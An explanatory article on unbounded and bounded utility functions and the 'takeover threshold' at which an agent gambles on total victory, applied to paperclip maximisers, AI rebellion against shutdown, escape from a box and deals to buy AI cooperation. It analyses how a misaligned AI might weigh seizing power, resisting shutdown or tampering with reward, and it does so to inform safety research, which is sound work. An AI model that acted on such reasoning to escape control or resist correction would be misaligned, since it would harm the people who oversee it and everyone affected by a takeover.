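# Unbounded utility functions and the pursuit of total victory over rivals

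## What it means for a utility function to be unbounded

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Some utility functions have a ceiling, a number that no outcome can score above, however good it is. A function without a ceiling is called unbounded. An agent with an unbounded function seems dangerous to have as a rival, because if some prize is always big enough to justify the gamble, the agent may stake everything on total victory, in which one agent controls all the resources within reach and no rival can take them back. This worry comes up mostly in writing about artificial intelligence, but the theory behind it is older and mostly concerns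 people and their bets.

### From preferences to numbers

The numbers come from preferences between gambles. Frank Ramsey proposed the method in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with three holidays. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. That ordering doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

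The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, because the new scale multiplies the old one by 4 and adds 1. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. The ratio between two differences stays the same under every such change. For example, Bangkok's lead over Amsterdam, divided by Cardiff's lead over Amsterdam, is 3/4 on the first scale and (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4 on the second. So it means nothing to say that an outcome has a utility of 4 on its own, or that one outcome is worth twice another. We also can't compare the utilities of two agents. A machine with utilities in the trillions does not necessarily want anything more strongly than a person whose utilities run from 0 to 1.

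Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a scale of this kind exists whenever an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, some mixture of the bad and the good is exactly as good as the middling one.
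- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

The theorem is about how an agent's preferences relate to one another. It does not require the agent to store or calculate utilities, and several philosophers have objected that an agent whose preferences fit a utility function need not really have one.

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet scores 0, carrying the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, and staying dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and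 leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

The decision changes because the umbrella's score is halfway between the worst and best scores in the first set but only a third of the way up in the second, where (4 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 1/3. The walker should gamble on dry weather whenever the chance of it exceeds that fraction, and 0.4 is below a half but above a third. If total victory replaces the dry walk and defeat replaces the soaking, the fraction becomes the takeover threshold, which is the chance of success above which an agent prefers a bid for total victory to its safe alternative.

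### With a ceiling and without

Let U be a utility function.

- U is **bounded** if there is some finite number B such that U(o) ≤ B for every outcome o, however good.
- U is **unbounded** if, for every number N, there is a conceivable outcome o with U(o) > N.

Both definitions concern the upper limit of a utility function. A function can also lack a lower limit, so that for any score there is a conceivable outcome that scores lower. An agent's utility function could have an upper limit but no lower one. "Unbounded" without a qualifier means having no upper limit.

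An agent with a bounded utility function can still always prefer more. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), a proposal for training AI systems to prefer modest sure gains, uses the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the agent's wealth in dollars. Utility rises with every dollar but never reaches 1. It is about 0.63 at $100, 0.993 at $500, and 0.99995 at $1,000.

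Whether a utility function has a ceiling is a real feature of an agent's preferences over gambles, and changing the function's zero and unit cannot alter it. For example, if U never exceeds B, then 4U + 1 never exceeds 4B + 1. But the ceiling makes no difference to how the agent ranks certain outcomes. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and scores n of them as n, which is unbounded. Scoring them as n/(1 + n) instead gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, always below 1, so this second function is bounded. Both functions rank every pile of paperclips in the same order, so an agent would choose identically under either unless it was offered bets.

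An unbounded utility function also requires infinitely many, increasingly good outcomes, because any finite set of outcomes has a highest score. These outcomes only need to be conceivable. If the universe has room for a fixed number of paperclips, that limits the score an agent can reach, but its utility function may still assign higher and higher scores to larger universes.

It is easy to confuse unbounded utility with infinite utility. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because eternal life has infinite value, turns on a single outcome of infinite worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, notes that an outcome like that violates continuity: any chance of it at all, however slight, would beat every finite good, so no mixture could exactly match a middling outcome. With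 an unbounded function every outcome has an ordinary finite utility, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. (Trouble can still arise from gambles with infinitely many prizes, whose expected utility may be infinite even when each prize is finite.)

An outcome can also have infinite utility without there being anything better. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* allows that a long and happy life might be such an outcome. The same paper reports an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that applies only if utility has no upper limit. In that case, for any chance of winning, however small, there is a prize good enough that an agent would prefer gambling on it to a long and happy life, even if losing would be far worse. Aumann concluded that utilities should be bounded, but the argument can also be read as a description of how an agent with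 unbounded utility would behave.

### Paperclips, resources and the shape of the curve

An agent's final goods are the things it values for their own sake, which might be paperclips or knowledge. Its resources are whatever it can turn into those goods, such as money, computing power, matter or energy. Rivals fight over resources, so what matters for conflict is utility as a function of resources, which can have a different shape from utility as a function of the final good.

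In Forethought's example, Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips, and separately assume that resources convert into paperclips at a constant rate. The AI is risk-neutral in resources, valuing a gamble at its average payout, only if that second assumption holds. If the AI uses up the easiest ore first, so that r units of resources yield √r million paperclips, its utility is still linear in paperclips, but each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the last. It will then prefer 30 units for sure to a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of none. If instead a factory must reach a certain size before it can make any paperclips, utility curves upwards over some range of resources, because extra steel is useless until there is enough to reach that size.

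In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli described a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows. His example was a lottery ticket, priced at 9,000 ducats, with an equal chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. He argued that a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a pauper would not, even though the ticket pays 10,000 on average and both men face the same odds. Each extra ducat is worth less to a man the more he already has, and over sums of this size the curve flattens much more for the pauper.

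The standard measure of the bend in a utility function is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a given gamble. Suppose an agent starts with nothing and has a half-chance of $100 and a half-chance of $0. Its certainty equivalent is the sum of money whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. If u(x) = √x, the expected utility is half of √100, which is 5, so the certainty equivalent is $25, since √25 = 5.

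| Utility of x dollars | Shape | Expected utility of the gamble | Certainty equivalent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | straight | 50 | $50 | none |
| √x | concave | 5 | $25 | none |
| x² | convex | 5,000 | about $71 | none |
| 1 − e^(−0.01x) | concave | about 0.316 | about $38 | 1 |

On a concave curve, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. An agent with such a curve is risk-averse in resources, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payout. On a convex curve, each extra dollar adds more utility than the last, and the agent will pay more than a gamble's average payout to take it. Thornley and MacAskill's standard example of a risk-averse AI takes a sure $40 over this same gamble. Both concave agents in the table would also take the $40, while the other two would choose the gamble. A concave function can still be unbounded, so the second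 column doesn't determine the last. For example, √x keeps getting flatter but eventually exceeds any number.

Risk aversion in this sense applies to resources such as dollars, steel or computing power. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot be risk-averse about utility itself, because by definition it values a half-chance of 10 units of utility and a half-chance of none the same as a certain 5. A prize stated in units of utility therefore already accounts for the agent's risk aversion about resources.

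### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of an agent with a linear, unbounded utility function. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to argue that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have anything like human motives. Its sole goal might be to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and a machine that then converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

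Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, had mentioned an intelligence devoted to making paperclips in a March 2003 mailing list post, some months before Bostrom presented the paper. It remains unclear who thought of it first. In Bostrom's version, people give the machine the wrong goal. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, Yudkowsky has since said that the intended lesson was about a different failure, in which a machine's makers give it some other goal but its internal processes converge on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. In his account, the paperclips are molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips.

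Neither story needs an exact utility function, but Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives one. It defines utility as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Ten paperclips that last a year count for as much as one that lasts ten years. Since one can always conceive of another paperclip or another second, the function has no upper bound. The entry adds that the agent may be a "bounded maximizer" without any change to the key ideas. "Bounded" here refers to limits on how well the agent can reason, so such an agent may still have unbounded utility.

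Arbital uses the example to illustrate three ideas about powerful AI. A machine that can rewrite itself will keep its goal, because a version of itself with another goal would make fewer paperclips. It will seek matter, energy and better technology, as would a machine with almost any other large goal. It could also destroy people without malice, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. "Paperclips" stands for any goal quite different from what humans value.

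Little of this depends on utility being linear in paperclips. The goal of making "as many as possible" fits every function that rises with each paperclip, including n/(1 + n), which never reaches 1. Bostrom's superintelligence is also quite possibly unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to stop it, and an agent that is sure to win has no gamble to assess. The function's shape and whether it has an upper bound start to matter once the machine has a rival, some chance of losing, and something worth keeping if it does not fight. Does an unbounded utility function then make winning outweigh everything else the agent could have? And can any real agent, whether a person, a computer or a trained AI system, have such a function?

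## Why a large enough prize outweighs the risk of losing

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe outcome, S, and a bid for total victory. The bid leads to victory, W, with probability p, and otherwise to defeat, L. The agent prefers W to S and S to L. Its expected utility from the bid is p·u(W) + (1 − p)·u(L), so it will bid when

p·u(W) + (1 − p)·u(L) > u(S).

If we subtract u(L) from both sides and divide by u(W) − u(L), this becomes

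p > (u(S) − u(L)) / (u(W) − u(L)).

The fraction on the right is the takeover threshold. The numerator is the utility the agent gives up if it bids and loses, and the denominator is the difference in utility between winning and losing. If S is a gamble, u(S) is its expected utility.

### How far the threshold can fall

Now hold S and L fixed and make victory better. The denominator grows while the numerator stays the same, so the threshold falls. For an unbounded utility function it falls towards zero. To get it below some tiny number ε, we need a victory for which

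u(W) > u(L) + (u(S) − u(L)) / ε.

The right-hand side may be enormous, but it is finite, so some conceivable outcome has a higher utility. Aumann's point about a long and happy life therefore applies to any safe outcome. As long as the chance of success isn't zero, some prize is large enough that the agent would rather gamble.

If utility is bounded, so that no outcome scores above B, the denominator can't exceed B − u(L), and the threshold can't fall below (u(S) − u(L)) / (B − u(L)). This minimum is above zero whenever the safe outcome is better than defeat, so a larger prize can't justify gambling on an arbitrarily small chance of winning.

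Take a paperclip maximiser whose utility is simply the number of paperclips. It can safely make a billion (10^9) of them. If it bids for victory and loses it makes none, and if it wins it makes 10^50. Its threshold is

(10^9 − 0) / (10^50 − 0) = 10^-41.

The agent would give up its billion paperclips for a chance of victory as low as about 10^-41. A fair coin has a slightly better chance than that of landing heads 136 times in a row, so the agent would bet on 136 heads but refuse to bet on 137. Making the safe outcome a trillion times larger raises the threshold only to 10^-29, and the agent would still bet on 96 heads in a row.

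The bounded function n/(1 + n), by contrast, gives a billion paperclips a score of 0.999999999, so an agent with that function would bid for victory only if its chance of winning were above 99.9999999%. Other bounded functions set a much lower threshold. The function n/(10^50 + n) is also bounded by 1, but it gives a billion paperclips a score of about 10^-41 and 10^50 paperclips a score of one half. The threshold is then about 2 × 10^-41, so this agent gambles almost as readily as the unbounded one. A bound makes an agent cautious only if the safe outcome scores a large fraction of the maximum.

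The general result also lets us choose the prize after someone has made the offer. A real universe holds a limited amount of matter, and in that universe an agent with an unbounded function may be content with a safe outcome. If victory would yield 10^50 paperclips and the chance of winning is 10%, the linear agent will settle for anything above 10^49. (A logarithmic utility function is unbounded too, and it takes far larger prizes to bring its threshold down this low.)

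The agent may be unsure how big the prize is. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that victory would yield 10^70 paperclips, because space might be larger than it looks. That possibility adds 10^64 to the expected utility of victory, so the agent would turn down a guaranteed billion paperclips for any chance of victory above about 10^-55. If the agent raises its estimate of the prize, it can therefore reject an offer it would have accepted before.

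Threats work by lowering u(L), which adds the same amount to the threshold's numerator and denominator and so raises it. If an agent's utility has no lower limit, a bad enough defeat can bring the threshold as close to 1 as we like. The paperclip maximiser, however, can't do worse than zero paperclips. Even if we could make defeat score minus a billion, its threshold would only double, to 2 × 10^-41. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes a similar point with a bargaining model of humans and AI. The losses humans can impose matter relative to what the AI can produce, so the same loss deters a more capable AI less.

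### An agent with little to lose

The threshold is also low when the safe outcome is hardly better than defeat. In Forethought's paper on risk-averse AIs, Thornley and MacAskill give this as a reason a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, might rebel. If the AI wants paperclips and openly starts making them, people will soon modify it or shut it down. If it rebels and fails, it ends up about as badly off as it would have been anyway.

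We can put the fear of shutdown and the size of the prize into one formula. Suppose that if the agent behaves, its operators keep it running with probability k, and it then gets a good outcome, G. Otherwise they shut it down, which it finds exactly as bad as defeat. The threshold becomes

k × (u(G) − u(L)) / (u(W) − u(L)).

Near-certain shutdown makes k tiny, just as an unbounded utility function can make the fraction tiny. If k is one in a thousand, the agent will bid at any chance of success above one in a thousand, even if victory is no better than G. So an agent with modest wants and a low ceiling on its utility might still risk everything on a small chance of victory. But people could dissuade this agent, unlike one with an unbounded utility function, by promising to leave it running.

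### From a drive for resources to the gap between peace and victory

Early writing on AI and resources did not involve thresholds. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including one to acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot will resist being turned off because it could no longer play chess. Space, time, matter and free energy would all help it play more chess, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others to get them.

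Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modeled the argument mathematically by dividing a universe into regions and giving an agent a utility function that sums its utilities for each region. They proved that an agent that doesn't care about a region loses nothing by exploiting it, provided it gets back at least the resources it used, as solar panels eventually produce the energy it took to make them. Their agent trades with others only as long as trade yields more resources than force would.

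The model has finitely many states, so the agent's utility is bounded. The agent can still have reason to seize everything within reach, but because each action's outcome is certain, it never has to decide how much risk of defeat the extra resources are worth.

Carl Shulman, whose comments Omohundro acknowledged in the Memphis talk, argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) that these drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less motive to try. He thought the likelihood of an attack depends mainly on how the AI's expected utility from cooperating compares with what it expects from successful aggression and from failure. These are the three utilities in the takeover threshold.

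Shulman suggested two ways to make aggression less attractive to AIs if nobody can build robustly safe ones. Developers could build systems that need few resources to be satisfied, and people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) applies the first idea to systems like today's. For example, if an AI wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, its developers can grant that using almost no resources. According to the essay, this stops being a reliable protection once such AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

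Both suggestions fail, at least in principle, for an agent with an unbounded utility function. No finite amount of what it wants will satisfy it completely. A lower chance of success weakens its motive to attack, as Shulman argued, but a large enough increase in the prize restores that motive.

### The price of peace with a risk-neutral AI

Thornley and MacAskill calculate how much people would have to offer an AI to keep it from rebelling. Suppose the AI is risk-neutral in resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If defeat is worth 0 to it and control of the whole universe is worth 1, rebellion is worth 0.5, so people must offer it more than half the universe. In general, the share they offer must exceed the AI's estimate of its chance of winning. An AI that thinks it has a one-in-a-trillion chance would still require more than 10^38 of the 10^50 paperclips.

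Small favours also require large rewards. In another example, people want the AI to settle a conjecture that matters for safety, but doing so would cut its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. If the AI later rebels and wins, it gets everything regardless of what it was promised, so a promised share x of the universe only makes a difference in the other 51% of cases. The AI accepts if 0.49 + 0.51x > 0.5, so people would have to offer it more than about 1.96% of the universe for one proof.

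They see three problems with promising half the universe. People would lose half of everything, the AI might soon be able to seize the rest, and it might not believe the promise. Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability q that people will keep the promise, and that otherwise it gets nothing. A promised share x is then worth qx to it, which must exceed 0.5. If q is 0.6, people must promise more than five sixths of the universe. If q is 0.5 or lower, even promising all of it isn't enough.

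The probability q that people keep their promise will probably fall as the promised payment x rises, since they save more by breaking a bigger promise. They also can't build up a record of giving away half the universe, as they can with paying small sums on time. Thornley and MacAskill give other reasons for an AI to be suspicious: developers control nearly all the information it sees, developers and users are likely to make fake offers to AIs, and a society that has changed radically by the time payment is due might not honour an old deal.

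Humans would also find it hard to trust a deal with an AI. Mohseni draws on the theory of war to note that a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms. An AI that had received half the universe could later try to take the rest, which gives people a reason not to hand over the first half.

An AI could demand more than half even if its utility were bounded, for example if it rose in a straight line up to one universe's worth of resources and then stopped. Thornley and MacAskill make a more general claim about unbounded utility in an appendix. If an AI's utility has no upper limit, then for any offer there is some possible payoff from winning that would make it rebel, however sure it is that it will receive what it was offered and however poor its chances of winning. They recommend training AIs to have a bounded, risk-averse utility function instead, so that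 small payments would be enough. Their claim is correct, but the possible payoffs have to include ones that our universe may be unable to supply. In practice, the AI's decision would depend on the payoff it believed it could get.

### Does the agent maximise expected utility?

The threshold applies to an agent that maximises expected utility. Omohundro expects AIs to do so because other agents could exploit them if they did not. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will spend time and energy travelling in circles. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the general form of this argument, according to which an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

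Even if the argument works, it doesn't establish whether utility has an upper limit. An agent with a bounded utility function can be perfectly consistent and no easier to exploit than one with an unbounded function. Omohundro also expected an AI to remove its irrationalities only where that didn't take too many resources, and perfect consistency takes a great many. Thornley and MacAskill point out that maximising expected utility is in general computationally intractable, so real AIs can at best approximate it.

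Approximation probably matters most when the chances are tiny. An AI might be able to distinguish a 50% chance of victory from a 40% chance, but it's hard to see what evidence would let it distinguish 10^-40 from 10^-42. Yet in the paperclip example it should bid only in the first case. A system that rounded both chances down to zero would keep its safe billion. It could still demand half the universe when it had an even chance of winning, so the rounding protects people only from an AI that is very unlikely to win.

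### Does it care about the long run?

Making 10^50 paperclips would take a very long time, and an agent might care less about paperclips the further off they are. Suppose it discounts them by 1% a year. A paperclip made 10,000 years from now counts for about 2 × 10^-44 of one made today, so 10^50 of them count for only about two million made today. The agent would rather have its billion now, even if victory were certain. Its utility function is still unbounded, because we can conceive of a universe in which victory yields more paperclips sooner.

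Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, modelled how patience and the risk of shutdown interact. An AI earns one unit of reward per time step for as long as it runs. At each step there is some chance that people shut it down for good. It can end that risk by seizing control, which takes one step and may carry a further penalty. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the AI gives to a reward one step away compared with the same reward now.

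| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Value of a costless takeover | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | none |

The short-sighted AI in the bottom row never seizes control, even though it has a 50% chance of being off after every step. It values future reward so little that it collects reward now instead of using a step to protect its future.

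Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it can fail, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the takeover threshold for each row is the value of cooperating divided by the value of a costless takeover. The threshold is about 51% for the AI in the top row and 58% for the one below. If the top row's discount factor is raised to 0.9999, its threshold drops to about 1%.

All of these AIs have bounded utility. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, total utility can never exceed 100. As the discount factor approaches 1, that maximum rises without limit and the threshold falls towards zero, so in this model a very patient AI behaves much like one with unbounded utility.

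*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that patience can also protect people. If a superintelligence had humanity trapped and were patient enough, it would take only part of what people produced, because taking everything would leave them producing less later. But the superintelligence in this example has already won. Its patience makes it a milder ruler but gives it no reason to leave power with anyone else. The example also assumes that the AI gains more from what people make than it would from using their land and materials itself.

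### Can it actually win?

If the chance of victory is exactly zero, no prize is large enough, because zero times any finite utility is zero. Otherwise, the chance depends on what the agent's rivals can do. Thompson's starting case is an AI that wants zinc and can either buy it or steal it. Stealing is better for the AI if it goes unpunished, but the AI buys the zinc if it knows that people will take back anything it steals and punish it. The AI is misaligned and acquisitive in both cases, and it trades in the second because stealing can't succeed.

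A bid for power also has costs, even when it might succeed. *Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper on the risks of advanced AI, considers the objection that these costs may outweigh the benefits, so we shouldn't expect an AI to try to disempower humanity. It replies that for many open-ended goals, massive amounts of power and resources are probably enough of an improvement over moderate amounts to justify the costs. The threshold formula supports the objection when the goal is modest, because a fixed cost can deter an agent that gains little from further resources. But the cost would have to be astronomical to deter an agent whose utility is linear in resources and that could win a universe.

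An AI's estimate of its odds may change as it develops. Thornley and MacAskill expect that an extremely powerful AI could be so confident of winning that no promise of payment would seem as certain, and it would then rebel even if its utility were bounded. They think that less powerful AIs, or the same AI earlier in training, will have more doubts. Such an AI knows that its training run might fail, that an apparent chance to take over might be a test, and that monitors might be watching. These doubts make a deal possible, but an AI with an unbounded utility function would rebel despite them if the prize were large enough.

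## Unbounded, insatiable and risk-neutral agents compared

If an agent's utility has no upper limit, then for any risk there is some conceivable prize large enough to outweigh it, but the prize in a real bid for power has a particular size and may be too small. The paperclip maximiser has three properties that are easy to confuse. Its utility is unbounded, it is insatiable (it always prefers more resources to less), and it is risk-neutral in resources. An agent whose utility rises linearly with resources, without limit, has all three. Other agents have only one or two, and they can choose very differently between peace and total victory.

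### The same gamble on six curves

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting 10^50 units of resources and otherwise gets nothing. The fourth column below gives its certainty equivalent for this gamble. The last column gives its takeover threshold if it instead securely holds 10^38 units, a trillionth of the total, and would lose them all in a failed bid for everything.

| Utility of w units | Upper limit | Always wants more | Certainty equivalent of the 1% chance | Takeover threshold |
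|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | none | yes | 10^48 | 10^-12 |
| √w | none | yes | 10^46 | 10^-6 |
| ln(1 + w) | none | yes | about 2 | 76% |
| w² | none | yes | 10^49 | 10^-24 |
| w up to 10^50, then flat | 10^50 | no | 10^48 | 10^-12 |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 1 | yes | about 1 | almost 100% |

The top four functions are all unbounded, yet the agent with the logarithmic function would sell its 1% chance for about two units, while the agent with the squared function would not sell for less than a tenth of the whole. For the logarithm, the gamble's expected utility is 0.01 × ln(1 + 10^50), or about 1.15, and ln(1 + w) equals 1.15 when w is about 2.2.

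The function that goes flat at 10^50 is bounded, and an agent with that function wants nothing more once it reaches that point. It still makes the same choices here as the linear agent. The logarithm and the function in the bottom row give similar answers, although only the latter has a ceiling. So we can infer very little about the last two columns from the second and third.

In principle, a large enough prize can still tempt the logarithmic agent to gamble. Suppose it must choose between 100 units for sure and a 1% chance of a prize W. It gambles only if 0.01 × ln(1 + W) is more than ln(101), so 1 + W must exceed 101^100, or about 10^200. If the chance of winning drops to 0.1%, the prize must exceed about 10^2004.

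A logarithmic curve doesn't guarantee caution, however, because caution also depends on where the curve bends. The function ln(1 + w) starts to flatten after the first unit or so. If utility is ln(1 + w/10^49) instead, the curve stays nearly straight until w gets close to 10^49, and the original 1% chance is worth about 2.4 × 10^47 guaranteed units, roughly a quarter of the linear agent's figure.

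### What a finite universe changes

One objection to the argument from ever larger prizes is that the universe may not contain them. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that our decisions can affect only a finite amount of value, unless our physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Nothing travels faster than light, and a given volume of space holds a limited amount of matter and information. They put the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings at about 3 × 10^42 kilograms, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter. That ordinary matter would make about 2 × 10^44 one-gram paperclips.

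If the agent is certain that it could never get more than 10^50 units, whether its utility has an upper limit makes no difference to its choices, because the part of the curve above 10^50 never enters into any calculation. We could flatten the linear function above that point, as in the table, and the agent would gamble as before. We could also take the cautious function 1 − e^(−0.01w) and make it rise in a straight line above 10^50. The new function would be unbounded, but the agent would still refuse every gamble it refused before.

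Insatiability matters mostly when an agent can take more without risking what it has. A comment in a LessWrong discussion, *utility functions without a maximum*, points out that an agent whose utility always rises with some good will consume all of it that it can access, so if the stock is finite, the agent only has to decide how to allocate it. An insatiable agent that was certain to win would therefore take everything. Once it has something to lose, insatiability alone doesn't explain why it would fight. The agent in the bottom row of the table always wants more, but it would keep its trillionth rather than fight, even with a 99.9% chance of winning.

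The remaining factor is the shape of the agent's utility curve between defeat, peace and victory. An agent accepts long odds if the curve is straight over that range, and even longer odds if it bends upwards. Yass (2024), in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, describes an extreme case where utility doubles with each extra unit of resources. An AI could end up like this if it learned to tamper with its own reward, because each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number it can store. Sandberg and Manheim mention a similar machine in passing, and calculate that the volume of the Milky Way could in theory store a number with about 3 × 10^133 digits.

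In one of Yass's stories, this agent has conquered everything except a single townhouse, where the last human lives with a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The agent's best plan for seizing the house without setting off the bomb has a one in eighty billion chance of working. It attacks anyway, and the bomb goes off. The agent needed to gain only 37 bits of memory to make the attack worthwhile, since 2^37 is more than eighty billion, and the house had room for hundreds of terabytes. The agent's reward could never have exceeded what the universe's matter could store, but this limit did not restrain it.

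A commenter on the essay argued that we should rarely meet a powerful agent like this, because it keeps gambling until it has nothing left. Yass replied that chances to gain a lot by risking everything may not be that common, and was not persuaded that we can stop preparing for such agents. Even if the commenter is right, the gamble that ruins the agent can also destroy other people, as in the story.

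### Salamon and Shulman on agents that want n copies

Perhaps most AIs would have utility curves that make them cautious. Salamon's 2011 conference talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, supports this. She was presenting joint work with Carl Shulman, who did most of it. She imagined an AI in a box that thinks it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape, and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it gets a small reward. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would choose the reward if it was confident of getting it.

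To see how common such AIs might be, Salamon considered a family of simple goals. Each AI wants copies of some particular genome, and its utility is the number of copies that exist, up to a maximum of n. What it does depends on n:

- If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to make all n copies. The AI prefers that trillionth for sure to a 10% chance of everything.
- If n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the whole universe is worth a trillion times as much as a trillionth of it. The AI prefers the 10% chance.
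- If n is far larger than that, the AI starts to care about strange physics. Suppose it sees a 10^-20 chance that some undiscovered physics would let it make 10^200 copies. That possibility is worth 10^180 copies in expectation, far more than it could make by ordinary means, so it devotes everything to finding out.

Salamon suggested that the last of these AIs, which might seem the most dangerous, may well be fairly risk-averse, because the ability to do physics experiments doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of universe one controls. In the work's abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman claimed more generally that diverse utility functions lead to risk aversion in resources, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". In the talk's example, the exceptions are the AIs for which n is close to the capacity of the universe.

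### How much physics can an agent do with a trillionth of the universe?

A simple model helps test whether the possibility of strange physics makes an agent cautious. Suppose one unit of resources makes one copy, and 10^50 units are within reach. If the strange physics exists, an agent with w units has a w/(w + K) chance of finding and using it, where K is the amount of resources that gives it an even chance. Because the 10^180 expected copies far exceed the 10^50 the agent could make by ordinary means, it compares its options almost entirely by this chance.

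Suppose first that K is 10^30. An agent with a trillionth of the universe, or 10^38 units, is within about one part in 10^8 of certain discovery, so owning the rest would add almost nothing. The agent would bid for total victory only if its chance of winning were above about 99.999999%, which makes it as cautious as Salamon suggested.

Now suppose that K is 10^50, because the crucial experiment needs a laboratory nearly the size of the universe. The agent's chance of success is only about 10^-12 if it keeps its trillionth, and one half if it controls everything. Its takeover threshold therefore falls to about 2 × 10^-12, so it gambles almost as readily as a linear agent.

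Cases in between can go either way. Another comment under Yass's essay suggests that it might be best to secure enough research capacity, such as a few galaxies of resources, and not gamble beyond that. The reachable universe has billions of galaxies, so a trillionth of it is a small part of one galaxy. If K is 10^40 units, about one galaxy in a universe of ten billion, then a trillionth of the universe gives the agent a 1% chance of discovery, and it would bid for everything even if its chance of winning were only about 1%. If an agent becomes cautious only once it owns a few galaxies, its caution does little to protect people who have only one galaxy.

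According to the same comment, competition for the new resources would complicate matters. Suppose research takes few resources, but the agent expects its rivals to take all but a trillionth of whatever it discovers. Peace is then worth a trillionth as much as victory, so the threshold is back at 10^-12. Salamon's conclusion therefore holds only if the agent expects to keep most of what it finds, even though it has left its rivals in control of nearly everything else.

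There may also be still larger prizes that demand larger laboratories. Suppose the agent thinks that the physics is probably of the cheap kind, but gives a 0.1% chance to a kind that needs a universe-sized laboratory and yields a million times as much. Counting the cheap prize as 1, peace is worth about 1 and victory is worth about 0.001 × 1,000,000 × ½ + 1, or 501. The threshold drops from nearly 100% to about 0.2%. An agent with unbounded utility can't set this possibility aside on the ground that it already has enough. (If it goes on adding ever larger prizes in this way, it may find that its expected utility has no finite value at all.)

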